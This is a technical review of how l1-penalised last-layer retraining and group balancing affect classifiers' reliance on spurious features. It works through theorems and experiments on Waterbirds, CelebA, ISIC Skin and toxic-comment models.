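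A strong l1 penalty, with λ between 0.30 and 0.52, removes B and keeps A. Without B to cancel the spurious part of A, the classifier depends on the background even though the data are perfectly balanced. It gets 91% of the majority right but only 54% of the minority. The earlier result, that balancing the data removes the spurious feature at every λ, therefore holds only when the core and spurious features occupy separate neurons.

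It is unclear how separate the core and spurious parts are in real networks. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) describes an experiment on this with two ResNet-18 networks trained on Coloured MNIST. The researchers computed one index of each neuron's response to the class and another of its response to the spurious attribute, colour, then sorted the neurons by which index was larger. With a small learning rate, most neurons that were class-dominant after about ten training steps stayed so, while those dominated by colour were less stable. Some neurons therefore seem to specialise. But a neuron counts as class-dominant even if its response to colour is only slightly weaker, and the researchers call the division into core and spurious parts an idealisation.

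In a related experiment on Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues gave a trained network each bird on a plain grey background, then the background alone. The two scores added up to roughly the score for the full image, which suggests that the network processes bird and background almost independently. But the same neurons could still respond to both. Neurons A and B, for example, each add a core part to a spurious part, and any linear classifier built on them would pass the same test.

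Counting the neurons that an l1 penalty keeps is therefore an unreliable way to measure reliance on spurious features. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) measures this reliance from the model's output instead. It combines the spurious part of one input with the core part of an unrelated input, then takes the covariance between the output and the first input's label. A model that ignores the spurious part scores zero, regardless of how its weights are arranged.

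### Selection among correlated features

An l1 penalty can also choose the wrong features when they are correlated with one another, even with unlimited data. Zhao and Yu give an example with two relevant features, x₁ and x₂, and an irrelevant one that overlaps with both:

$$x_3=\tfrac23x_1+\tfrac23x_2+\tfrac13e,\qquad y=2x_1+3x_2+\text{noise}$$

All three features have variance 1, and e is independent noise. Given x₁ and x₂, x₃ adds no information about y. But its covariance with y is 10/3, compared with 2 for x₁ and 3 for x₂, so by the entry rule it is the first to get a nonzero weight. In Zhao and Yu's simulation with 1,000 examples, x₃ entered the model first and stayed in as λ fell. When they changed the coefficient of x₁ from 2 to −2, the covariance of x₃ with y fell to 2/3, and a suitable λ selected only x₁ and x₂.

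Zhao and Yu call the general requirement the irrepresentable condition. To check it for an irrelevant feature, we regress that feature on the relevant ones, multiply each regression coefficient by the sign of the corresponding feature's true weight, and add the results. The sum must lie strictly between −1 and 1. In the example, it is 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3 with the original weights and zero after one weight changes sign. Zhao and Yu proved that this condition is almost necessary and sufficient for the lasso to find the right features reliably as the number of examples grows.

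The condition becomes hard to meet when there are many features. Zhao and Yu drew 1,000 random correlation matrices for each of several sizes. With eight features, one relevant, the condition always held. With 256 features, it held for 19.5% of the matrices when 32 features were relevant and for none when 64 were. A last layer has 2,048 features, and there is no particular reason to expect the condition to hold there, though random matrices may be a poor model of a trained network's features.

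With only two features, the condition always holds unless they are perfectly correlated. This is consistent with the earlier example, in which the penalty dropped the core feature. A feature is "relevant" here if it has a nonzero weight in the linear model that generates the labels. On imbalanced data, the best linear predictor in the two-feature example uses both features, so even perfect selection in Zhao and Yu's sense would keep both, without separating core features from spurious ones.

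According to *Regularization and Variable Selection via the Elastic Net*, the lasso may give poor results when features far outnumber examples or when features are highly correlated. The first condition holds for DFR on Waterbirds, which has about four features per example, and the second probably does too, since many neurons in a trained network respond to similar things. The elastic net adds an l2 penalty to the l1 penalty, which encourages correlated features to enter the model together.

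It often matters little which of several correlated neurons the penalty keeps, for example when two neurons both detect the shape of the bill. It matters more when one of them responds to both the core and the spurious feature. Suppose the imbalanced example has one neuron for each feature and a third that responds equally to both. The mixed neuron's correlation with the label is 0.82, just above the spurious neuron's 0.81, so it enters first as λ decreases. For λ between 0.76 and 0.82, the penalty keeps only the mixed neuron, and the classifier gets 37% of the minority right, compared with 2% when the penalty keeps the spurious neuron instead.

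## Theorems and simulations on group balance and loss weights

Balancing the groups or weighting the loss changes what a linear classifier learns even without a penalty. Most of the proofs and simulations of this effect have no l1 penalty, so they show how much balance can do alone. The results for small datasets also show where a penalty can help.

### Standard and balanced training with unlimited data

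In the paper that introduces RAD, Stromberg and colleagues prove a theorem about linear classifiers fitted with squared loss to unlimited data. It involves no l1 penalty. They assume two equally common classes, two attribute values and two minority groups of equal size. They also make three assumptions about the features:

- All four groups have the same covariance, meaning the same spread in every direction, and are symmetric around their means.
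- The four group means form a parallelogram. On Waterbirds, this would mean that changing the background shifts the mean by the same amount for both kinds of bird.
- The shift between classes and the shift between attribute values are orthogonal when we measure distances relative to the spread. This holds if the core and spurious parts of the features have independent noise.

Let D be the distance between the class means for a fixed attribute value, and S the distance between the attribute means within a class, both relative to the spread. Let π be each minority group's share of the data. The worst-group accuracy of standard training is then

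$$\Phi\left(\frac{D^2-kS^2}{2\sqrt{D^2+k^2S^2}}\right),\qquad k=\frac{1-4\pi}{1+2\pi(1-2\pi)S^2}$$

For Gaussian features, Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The number k measures how much the classifier relies on the spurious direction. It is zero when the groups are balanced (π = 1/4) and approaches 1 as the minority groups disappear. (This is the formula that Stromberg and colleagues derive in their proof. Where they state the result, they print 2(D + kS) as the denominator, which doesn't follow from the derivation.)

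With each minority group at 2.5% of the data, the formula gives these worst-group accuracies:

| Core separation D | Spurious separation S | Standard training | Balanced groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 68.0% | 93.3% |
| 3 | 2 | 81.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 3 | 38.1% | 84.1% |

Balancing makes the worst-group accuracy equal to Φ(D/2), which doesn't depend on the spurious separation. Without balancing, the outcome depends heavily on which separation is larger, much as in the two-feature example with an l1 penalty.

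Balancing lowers average accuracy. In the first row, standard training gets 98.1% of the majority right and averages 96.6%, while the balanced classifier gets 93.3% in every group. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* proves a similar trade-off between test loss and reliance on the spurious part of the input. Choosing a penalty by average accuracy on imbalanced data can therefore favour a classifier that relies on spurious features. DFR and RAD avoid this by using worst-group accuracy to choose their settings.

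The formula contains only D, S and π, and none of these changes if we apply an invertible linear map to the neurons. The theorem therefore gives the same accuracy whether a feature occupies one neuron or a hundred. An l1 penalty is sensitive to that difference, so we can't use the theorem to predict which features the penalty would keep.

### Downsampling and upweighting

Two common ways to balance groups are downsampling and upweighting. Downsampling, which DFR uses, discards examples until every group is the size of the smallest. Upweighting keeps every example and multiplies its loss by a factor inversely proportional to the size of its group. With unlimited data the two are equivalent. If one of four groups makes up a share π of the data and each of its examples has weight 1/(4π), the group carries a quarter of the total weight in the loss, as it would after downsampling.

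Welfert, Stromberg and Sankar (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees of Data Augmented Last Layer Retraining Methods*, prove this for any loss and any number of groups. One of their corollaries includes an l1 penalty and shows that DFR's objective has the same minimum as l1-penalised upweighting when data are unlimited. This follows easily, because adding the same penalty to two identical losses leaves them identical. The corollary doesn't establish which weights are zero at that minimum.

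Without the orthogonality assumption, their formula for the balanced weights also implies that the classifier's score can depend on the spurious attribute even when the groups are balanced. This happens when the noise in the core and spurious parts is correlated, because the classifier can then use the spurious part to cancel some of the noise in the core part.

With limited data, downsampling and upweighting are no longer equivalent, because downsampling discards information. Welfert and colleagues prove, again without an l1 penalty, that the squared error in the fitted weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n for upweighting, where n is the number of examples, and 1/m for downsampling, where m is the size of the smallest group.

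These rates overstate the advantage of upweighting when the minority is very small. In the CelebA validation set, each of the 182 blond men would get about 47 times the weight of a non-blond woman. The 19,867 weighted images would be equivalent to about 2,600 equally weighted ones, by the standard formula for effective sample size (the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares). That is still more than the 728 images left after downsampling.

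The theory doesn't establish which method will do better on a particular benchmark. When Welfert and colleagues retrained last layers with a strong l1 penalty, upweighting had higher worst-group accuracy on Coloured MNIST (94.6% against 93.0%). Downsampling did better on CelebA (80.7% against 78.3%), but its result had a standard deviation of 3.1 points.

### Wrong group labels

Both forms of balancing need group labels, and the rest of the theorem by Stromberg and colleagues covers errors in those labels. They assume that each example's attribute label is flipped independently with probability p and that its class label is always correct. The flips don't affect standard training, which ignores attribute labels. Downsampling and upweighting perform worse together as p rises, and at p = 0.5 they do no better than standard training.

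With both separations equal to 3 and each minority group at 2.5% of the data, the worst-group accuracies are:

| Attribute labels flipped | Worst-group accuracy after balancing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 93.3% |
| 5% | 88.5% |
| 10% | 84.2% |
| 20% | 76.8% |
| 50% | 68.0% |

A few flips do so much damage because the majority is so large. With 10% of labels flipped, each minority group keeps 2.25% of the data under its correct label, but majority examples amounting to 4.75% of the data are added under the same label. About two thirds of the examples labelled as minority are therefore majority examples. Downsampling on these labels raises each true minority group from 2.5% to only 8.2% of the data, compared with 25% if the groups were balanced.

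If the attribute is already balanced within each class, as in the Waterbirds validation set, flips do no harm because equal numbers of examples move in each direction.

Stromberg and colleagues use this result to motivate RAD, and they also measured declines on benchmarks. But RAD replaces human labels with its own, which also contain errors. Unlike random flips, those errors depend on the features of each example, so we can't use the theorem to determine how much they matter.

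### The best loss weights with limited data

Last-layer retraining can have as many features as examples, so assuming unlimited data approximates it poorly. In *Thumb on the Scale*, Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) study the case where the ratio of features to examples, δ, stays fixed as both grow. They consider two classes of unequal size rather than four groups, with Gaussian features, squared loss and no l1 penalty.

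With unlimited data, the right weight for the minority class is the ratio of the class sizes. If the minority makes up a share π₊ of the data and the majority a share π₋, the weight that equalises the two errors at a given δ is

$$\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}+\left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+-\delta}$$

For a 20% minority and δ = 0.2, the ratio of class sizes is 4 and the second term adds 3, so the best weight is 7. This weight minimizes the larger of the two errors, provided that raising the weight always lowers the minority's error and raises the majority's.

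Solving their equations for this case, with the two class means 4 standard deviations apart, gives these errors:

| Method | Minority error | Majority error |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 9.36% | 1.67% |
| Weight 4 | 5.65% | 4.09% |
| Weight 7 | 5.51% | 5.51% |
| Downsampling | 9.12% | 9.12% |

The paper calls the larger weight much better than the usual one, but here it lowers the worst error by only 0.14 points. The harm from downsampling is much more noticeable. Discarding 60% of the examples raises δ from 0.2 to 0.5, so downsampling balances the errors mainly by making the majority's error as high as the minority's.

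The formula works only when δ is below 2π₊, meaning there are fewer features than twice the number of minority examples. With more features than that, the classifier approaches an exact fit of the minority training examples as the weight grows, partly by fitting chance patterns in their noise that don't help on new examples. Once the fit is nearly exact, raising the weight further changes almost nothing, and test error is still higher for the minority than for the majority. In the example, reducing the minority from 20% to 10% would be enough to reach this limit.

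Counting every feature probably exaggerates the problem for real networks. On a CelebA task with hair texture as the label, three directions captured 99% of the variance in the last-layer features of a ResNet-34. *Thumb on the Scale* therefore uses 3 as the number of features when it computes the best weight. With 20 retraining images, that weight gave a much lower worst-class error than the ratio of class sizes. With 1,000 images, the ratio of class sizes was still not the best weight, although in theory it should be close to it.

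Limited data may also help explain why RAD's search on Coloured MNIST starts at a factor of 20 rather than near 9. Stromberg and colleagues retrain there on about 7,500 images with 2,048 features, or 0.27 features per image, which is above the limit of 0.2 for a 10% minority class. The comparison is loose because RAD weights groups and uses an l1 penalty that removes features.

### How a classifier memorises the minority

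With enough noise features, a classifier can memorise every example it would otherwise get wrong.

The toy problem of Idrissi and colleagues has no l1 penalty. Standard training on it uses 1,200 noise features to memorise the minority. The spurious attribute agrees with the label in 90% of examples. The core feature alone would misclassify about one example in 100 billion, so the classifier does not need the spurious feature. But the spurious feature has four times the scale of the core feature, and gradient-based training learns large-scale features faster.

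Downsampling led the classifier to use the core feature instead, because the spurious feature no longer predicted the label. Upweighting also worked, but only with carefully timed early stopping, because worst-group accuracy fell as training continued.

Whether the l1 penalty selects the spurious feature in this simulation depends on how the features are scaled. If we standardised them, as DFR does, a strong l1 penalty would keep the core feature even on the imbalanced data, because the core feature's correlation with the label is 0.99 and the spurious feature's is 0.79.

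*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) shows how a classifier can learn to rely on the spurious feature even when the core and spurious features have the same scale. Among classifiers that fit the training data perfectly, training tends to find the one with the smallest weights. Memorising an example requires extra weight on noise features, so this favours the classifier that has to memorise the fewest examples.

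Suppose a dataset has 950 majority and 50 minority examples, the core feature predicts the label correctly 77% of the time, and the spurious feature matches the spurious attribute 98% of the time.

| Training data | Errors to memorise, using only the spurious feature | Errors to memorise, using only the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| 950 majority, 50 minority | 68 | 230 |
| 50 majority, 50 minority | 50 | 23 |

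On the full data, using the spurious feature and memorising the minority takes a smaller weight norm than using the core feature. After downsampling, the core feature takes the smaller norm. Upweighting doesn't change the counts in the first row, so it doesn't change which option has the smaller norm.

Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression with no l1 penalty. Classifiers that use only the spurious feature can fit the data with a squared weight norm that grows with the number of minority examples, while the norm for classifiers that use only the core feature grows with the total number of examples. When the minority is at most one example in 2,001 and the spurious feature is nearly noiseless, enough noise features reduce worst-group accuracy to a third or less, with or without upweighting. In a comparable case without noise features, the upweighted classifier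 correctly classifies more than three quarters of every group.

They found the same pattern in real images when they trained networks of different sizes on CelebA with upweighting. The smallest network couldn't fit all its training examples and reached 74.4% worst-group accuracy, while networks large enough to fit them all scored below 40%. With downsampling, a large network reached 84.9% using 3.4% of the training data.

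### Extreme examples

Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, give another reason downsampling can help a classifier that fits its training data perfectly. They study the maximum-margin classifier with no l1 penalty. This classifier leaves the widest gap between the two classes, and only the examples closest to the other class determine its position.

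In a large group, those examples lie further from the group's mean. The largest of 3,498 draws from a normal distribution is typically about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 2.3 for the largest of 56. The majority groups therefore extend further towards the boundary and tilt it in the spurious direction. Downsampling makes all groups extend equally far. Uniformly distributed features have a fixed maximum, so group size hardly matters. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that in this case the classifier approaches the core classifier without downsampling.

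The tilt toward the spurious feature is fairly small in the worked Gaussian example. The conditions in that example keep the spurious weight below 41% of the core weight, and the bound is about 12% for groups of 3,498 and 56 examples. The theorem therefore doesn't describe a classifier that mostly ignores the core feature.

Their experiments suggest that neither extremes nor memorisation fully explains why balancing helps. They reduced the last-layer features of a trained ResNet-50 to four numbers per image and fitted a linear classifier to those. Balancing still raised worst-group accuracy from 66% to 89% on Waterbirds and from 40% to 83% on CelebA. With only four weights, the classifier can't memorise hundreds of rare images, and it makes so many errors that the extreme examples alone probably don't determine it. The theorem for unlimited data gives a simpler explanation, which is that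 balancing removes the correlation between the spurious feature and the label.

### What memorisation adds to the case for a penalty

With unlimited data, a pure-noise feature is uncorrelated with the label, so its best weight is zero with or without a penalty. Theorems about unlimited data therefore can't show any benefit from removing noise features. With few examples, a model can use those features to memorise the training data, and a strong enough l1 penalty prevents this by setting their weights to zero.

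Preventing memorisation also makes loss weights effective again. For an example with a large correct score s, the logistic loss is about e⁻ˢ, so multiplying the loss by 9 has the same effect as lowering the score by ln 9, about 2.2. If the classifier can fit every example and nothing limits the size of its weights, all the scores keep growing and a difference of 2.2 becomes negligible. The upweighted and unweighted classifiers then converge to the same solution. A penalty keeps the scores moderate, so the difference still matters.

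Sagawa and colleagues tested this with an l2 penalty. Their Waterbirds experiment is close to last-layer retraining, because they fitted logistic regression to 10,000 random combinations of features from a frozen network. They varied the penalty strength from 10⁻⁹ to 100, with these results:

- Standard training had poor worst-group accuracy at every strength.
- Upweighting needed a strong penalty, and did best when the classifier still made errors on its training data.
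- Downsampling did reasonably well at most strengths.

The strong penalty that helped the upweighted classifier also lowered its average accuracy. If an l1 penalty behaves the same way, removing the penalty should hurt RAD-UW's second fit, which relies on loss weights, more than it hurts DFR, which downsamples. But DFR has far fewer examples than features, so it may gain more from removing noise than these l2 results suggest.

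## Experiments on what the frozen features contain

An l1 penalty can only select among features the frozen network already computes. If nothing in those features separates waterbirds from landbirds, no retraining data or value of λ will produce a good classifier.

### Birds without backgrounds

Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird more or less often. They tested each network, with its original last layer, on ordinary images and on the same birds against plain grey. (The grey images form only two groups, one for each kind of bird.)

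| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained without any images of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. It classified 38.4% of its worst group correctly on ordinary images, but about 94% when the backgrounds were removed. The bird therefore already moved the score toward the correct class, but a misleading background outweighed it.

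The network in the last row saw only grey backgrounds in training, so it can't have learned that lakes go with waterbirds. Yet it did no better on ordinary images than the network trained at 95%. Unfamiliar backgrounds can apparently lower worst-group accuracy a lot without any spurious correlation, so a low score doesn't prove that a network has learned one.

The result also holds when the roles of bird and background are reversed. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks to recognise the background, with the bird as the spurious feature. When the two were fully correlated, worst-group accuracy was 36.1% on ordinary images and 92.7% on backgrounds without birds. This is evidence against the idea that a background is simply easier to learn than a bird.

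All these networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, which has many bird classes. They may have been able to recognise birds before they saw any Waterbirds images, so the table doesn't show that a network learns core features from data with a strong spurious correlation. Testing that requires networks trained from scratch.

### Dominoes and Coloured MNIST

Each image in the Dominoes datasets consists of two small pictures, one above the other. The top picture, a handwritten 0 or 1, is the spurious feature. The bottom picture determines the label and is harder to recognise. It shows a 7 or a 9 in MNIST-MNIST, a coat or a dress in MNIST-Fashion, and a car or a truck in MNIST-CIFAR. Kirichenko and colleagues made the top picture agree with the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images, then trained a small ResNet-20 from random weights.

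At 100% correlation, the top digit is enough to classify every training image, and the networks' worst-group accuracy was 0% on all three datasets. To find out whether the features still contained information about the bottom picture, Kirichenko and colleagues fitted an l1-penalised logistic regression to the features on group-balanced data. At 95% and 99% correlation, the regression almost matched a network trained and tested with the top half blacked out. At 100%, it still did well on MNIST-MNIST and MNIST-Fashion but failed on MNIST-CIFAR.

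A further baseline, in the appendix, changes how we should read the results at 100% correlation. They trained a network on the top digit alone and then retrained its last layer on the full images. Its features were learned without the bottom picture, but its accuracy was still just over 92% on both MNIST-MNIST and MNIST-Fashion. On MNIST-CIFAR it was 61.4%. The networks trained on full images at 100% correlation were clearly better only on MNIST-MNIST, with 99% accuracy. On MNIST-Fashion they did about as well as the baseline, whose features for distinguishing a 0 from a 1 happen to distinguish most coats from dresses too. Their high score there is therefore no evidence that they had learned anything about clothes.

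The frozen features don't distinguish cars from trucks nearly as well. With two classes, an accuracy of 61.4% is not far above guessing, and a better choice of penalty could not have fixed the classifier.

On the five-class version of Coloured MNIST, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small convolutional network from scratch and retrained its last layer with DFR:

| Training digits with their class's usual colour | Worst-group accuracy before DFR | After DFR |
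|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

Standard training reached 94.5% when colour and class were unrelated, so retraining recovers nearly all of that at 95% correlation and much of it even at 100%. But handwritten digits are so simple that a linear classifier on raw pixels recognises most of them, and Kirichenko and colleagues give no baseline here like the one for Dominoes. Some of the 77.3% probably comes from features that carry the digit's shape even though the network never learned to use it. The drop from 91.6% to 77.3% suggests that the network does learn something about shape from the last few exceptions to the colour rule.

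They ran a similar test on the real benchmarks by deleting the minority groups before training the network. They then retrained the last layer on group-balanced data that included the deleted examples. This raised worst-group accuracy from 31.9% to 89.9% on Waterbirds, from 21.7% to 89.0% on CelebA, from 66.0% to 73.0% on MultiNLI and from 8.4% to 66.5% on CivilComments.

The CelebA result is less surprising than it looks because Kirichenko and colleagues deleted only the blond men. The network still had to separate blond women from other women, which it couldn't do by gender. On Waterbirds, the deletion does make the background a perfect predictor, but the network already had features from ImageNet pretraining.

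### How much comes from pretraining

Kirichenko and colleagues also separated the effect of ImageNet from the effect of training on the benchmark. After DFR, worst-group accuracy was:

| Feature extractor | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, then trained on the benchmark | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet weights only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet weights, then trained on the benchmark | 92.9% | 88.3% |

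ImageNet pretraining matters much more on Waterbirds than on CelebA. Without it, the retrained Waterbirds classifier was barely better than chance on its worst group, and its average accuracy was only 62.6%. The training set, with fewer than 5,000 images, was too small for the network to learn what a waterbird looks like. CelebA has more than 160,000 training images, and a network trained on those alone came within a few points of the best result. So when DFR succeeds on Waterbirds, it does so mostly by selecting features that the network learned from ImageNet.

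Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, extended this to larger networks. They used DFR to measure feature quality, retraining the last layer of every network in the same way and comparing the resulting worst-group accuracies. A large ConvNext, a modern convolutional network, scored 94.0% on Waterbirds with features that had not been trained on Waterbirds, and 94.3% with features that had. It had been pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet whose classes include many of the Waterbirds species. They conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main test of feature learning. The same applies to tests of feature selection.

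Worst-group accuracy after DFR rose almost linearly with average accuracy across 78 networks on Waterbirds and 78 on CelebA, with different architectures and pretraining. The best ConvNext reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. Convolutional networks and vision transformers followed the same trend. Before retraining, the relation was much weaker, and many Waterbirds networks had a worst-group accuracy near 20% regardless of their average accuracy.

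The training method mattered far less than the network. On Waterbirds, training to minimise the loss of the worst-performing group gave 90.6% worst-group accuracy, against 68.8% for standard training. After DFR, standard training was slightly ahead, at 91.1% against 90%. Once they had retrained the last layer, Izmailov and colleagues found no method that beat standard training by more than one or two points on any of their datasets. Specialised training seems to improve mainly the last layer, which DFR replaces.

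A network's errors before retraining are a poor guide to what its features contain. On CelebA, networks trained without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining and the highest after it. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds with strong weight decay, and DFR raised its worst-group accuracy from 24.1% to 88.0%.

DFR is a biased measure of which features a network has learned, because its l1 penalty favours features that are encoded in a few neurons. A low score can mean that a feature is missing, or that it is present but a sparse classifier can't recover it.

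Izmailov and colleagues also retrained the last layer to predict the spurious attribute instead of the label. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was about 91% for the background, almost the same as for the bird, so the features available under the penalty include good predictors of both. On CelebA, gender became harder to predict from the features of many of the networks as they were trained to predict hair colour. This is a difficulty for RAD, whose first classifier is supposed to find gender in such features.

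### Core features that fade before the last layer

A network can compute a core feature in its middle layers and lose it before the last layer. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured where this happens. They divided each network into six blocks and trained some blocks on clean data, where the spurious feature was uninformative, and the others on skewed data, where that feature usually agreed with the label.

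Suppose the early blocks of a network are trained on skewed data and the later blocks on clean data. If this network makes more errors than one trained entirely on clean data, the early blocks' output must be missing some of the core information. Tsoy and Konstantinov call this forgetting. By training the early blocks on clean data and the later ones on skewed data, they could measure how much the early blocks increase the later blocks' use of the spurious feature.

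In experiments on Waterbirds, CelebA and small photographs watermarked with a digit, shallow layers mostly encoded spurious features, and deep layers mostly lost core ones. No single block accounted for the whole effect, and its distribution across layers varied a lot between datasets and architectures. Last-layer retraining can't recover the lost features, because it trains only on the output of the earlier blocks.

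If deep layers lose core information, a linear classifier on an earlier layer should sometimes do better than one on the last layer. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, froze published networks and fitted classifiers to each layer, using data in which the training correlation no longer held. For ResNets, the best earlier layer beat the last one by 16.8 points on Coloured MNIST and by 6.3 points of worst-group accuracy on MultiCelebA, a harder variant of CelebA. For vision transformers, the differences on three datasets ranged from −0.2 to +1.3 points. Picking the best of several layers could by itself produce a gain of about a point, but not one of 16.8 points.

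Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, let a penalty choose among the features of all layers at once. They joined the features into one long list and fitted a linear classifier to balanced data with a group lasso, a relative of the l1 penalty that keeps or drops all of a feature's weights together. They kept the features with the largest weights and trained a new classifier on those, again with balanced data. HAM10000 in their results is a set of skin lesion photographs:

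| Dataset | DFR, last layer only | Features from all layers |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 85.99% | 88.59% |
| HAM10000 | 67.31% | 69.69% |
| Waterbirds | 92.76% | 90.85% |

The gain on CelebA is several times the standard deviation between runs, but the gain on HAM10000 is about one standard deviation, so it may be due to chance. On Waterbirds the extra features made performance worse, perhaps because the last layer already had what the classifier needed and the added features made it easier to fit noise.

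Hameed and colleagues then repeated the selection step on imbalanced data, and the penalty selected more features from the lower layers. They attribute this to strong spurious features in those layers. If they are right, this is the effect Stromberg and colleagues expect from RAD. But Hameed and colleagues counted how many selected features came from each layer and did not test what those features respond to.

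Depth is not a reliable substitute for such a test. When Uselis and Oh fitted classifiers to the original, imbalanced CelebA training set, an earlier layer did better than the last one, by a margin they give as 20%. If lower layers mainly offered spurious features, we would expect the opposite. (The last layer may have been at a special disadvantage here, since the network had already fitted those images.)

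Retraining the later layers can also recover lost features, but doing so requires more data than these validation sets contain. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained increasingly large parts of the network from scratch on the balanced Waterbirds validation data. Worst-group accuracy was 93.1% when they retrained only the last layer, 90.7% for the last block of layers and 35.6% for the whole network.

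### Which neurons DFR keeps

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined which of the available features the penalty selected. They applied DFR to Waterbirds and to ISIC Skin, which contains photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign photographs show a coloured patch on the patient's skin, and none of the malignant ones do. They created the missing group by pasting patches into malignant photographs, 60 for validation and 479 for testing.

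DFR set 96% of the weights to zero on ISIC Skin and 65% on Waterbirds. With 2,048 features, that leaves about 80 in use on ISIC Skin and 720 on Waterbirds. The averaging step in DFR may explain much of the difference. The ISIC Skin validation set has 60 images in each group, so every balanced subset is the same and averaging adds no features. On Waterbirds the subsets differ, so averaging makes the layer less sparse.

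Le and colleagues then drew activation maps, which mark the parts of an image where a neuron responds most. On ISIC Skin they found three kinds of neuron:

- Some responded to the patch, the surrounding skin or the edge of the image, and hardly to the lesion. The examples came from neurons that DFR had dropped.
- Some responded only to the lesion, even with a patch in the picture. DFR had given these large weights.
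- Some responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but switched to the patch when there was one. DFR had kept some of these too.

This is the most direct evidence that DFR drops spurious neurons, but it is limited. Le and colleagues looked for purely spurious neurons only among those with zero weight, and for core neurons among those with large weights, so they could not have found a purely spurious neuron that DFR kept. They also give no counts, so we don't know whether the mixed neurons make up a tenth of the retained layer or most of it.

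The mixed neurons resemble neuron A in the earlier two-neuron example, which a strong l1 penalty kept even on balanced data. Calling such a neuron "core" or "spurious" would be arbitrary, and looking at it alone can't show whether other neurons cancel its response to the patch.

Maps for the whole classifier avoid this last problem because they combine all the neurons according to their weights. Le and colleagues show three such maps, all for benign lesions with a patch. After DFR, the lesion dominated all three, but the patch still contributed to two. But each point on a map depends on a large part of the image, so a bright spot over the patch may partly reflect the lesion. Le and colleagues also warn that the maps may be inaccurate and that the findings may not hold for other datasets.

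The accuracies in the same experiment are at least as informative:

| ISIC Skin group | Before DFR | After DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, with patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 64.4% to 85.8%, but both figures are for the group that was worst before retraining. After retraining, benign lesions without a patch were the worst group, so worst-group accuracy by the usual definition rose only to 77.7%.

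After DFR, accuracy was higher on lesions with a patch than on those without, by 18 points for benign lesions and 13 for malignant ones. A classifier that ignored patches should not show this gap, and one that treated any patch as a sign of a benign lesion would do worse on malignant lesions with patches. One possible explanation is that the patches on benign lesions are real and those on malignant lesions are pasted. If the features encode this difference, the retrained layer could use a pasted patch as a sign of malignancy. Balancing the groups would not prevent this, because the kind of patch still predicts the label perfectly in the balanced data.

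Changing the image is a better test of reliance than looking at neurons. Kirichenko and colleagues placed each object on seven other backgrounds and checked whether their ImageNet classifier's prediction changed. The prediction stayed the same in 87.5% of cases with a last layer fitted to ordinary images, and in 92.4% with one retrained on random backgrounds. That retraining used an l2 penalty, so the result is evidence about the data and the features rather than about l1.

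### Sparse layers fitted to ordinary data

RAD's first step fits a sparse classifier to data that has not been balanced. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) also refits last layers on ordinary training data, using an elastic net, but its purpose is to make them small enough for people to inspect. It chooses the sparsest layer within 5% of the best validation accuracy. For an ImageNet ResNet-50, using 20 to 30 features per class reduced accuracy only from 74.0% to 72.2%.

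Classifiers of toxic comments showed clear signs of spurious features. In a BERT model with a sparse last layer, words for nationalities, religions and sexual identities made up 27% of the words that most activated the neurons indicating toxicity. For the ten neurons with the largest weights in the original dense layer, the figure was 7.5%.

The top neurons of a dense layer reveal little about what the whole layer does. With only its five largest weights, the dense layer classified 55% of a balanced test set correctly, where guessing gives 50%. The sparse layer reached 82% with five. The dense layer may use identity words just as much, through hundreds of small weights. Comparing top neurons therefore doesn't show that sparsity made the model rely more on identity words, which the claim about imbalanced data would predict.

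Wong and colleagues compared the sparse and dense versions more directly using a second model, which its developers had trained to avoid this bias. In this model, identity words made up 43% of the words for neurons that indicated a *harmless* comment. Wong and colleagues added the word "christianity" to the end of toxic sentences that the sparse version had classified correctly. The sparse version then classified 74.4% of them as harmless, and the dense version 62.2%. This test measures the model's output, so cancellation between neurons can't distort the result. Even so, the difference may have little to do with feature selection. In the three examples they print, the sparse version's score started at 0.51 or 0.52 and dropped by 0.03 to 0.06, crossing the threshold of 0.5. A model whose scores lie close to the threshold will change its answers easily even if each word has a small effect.

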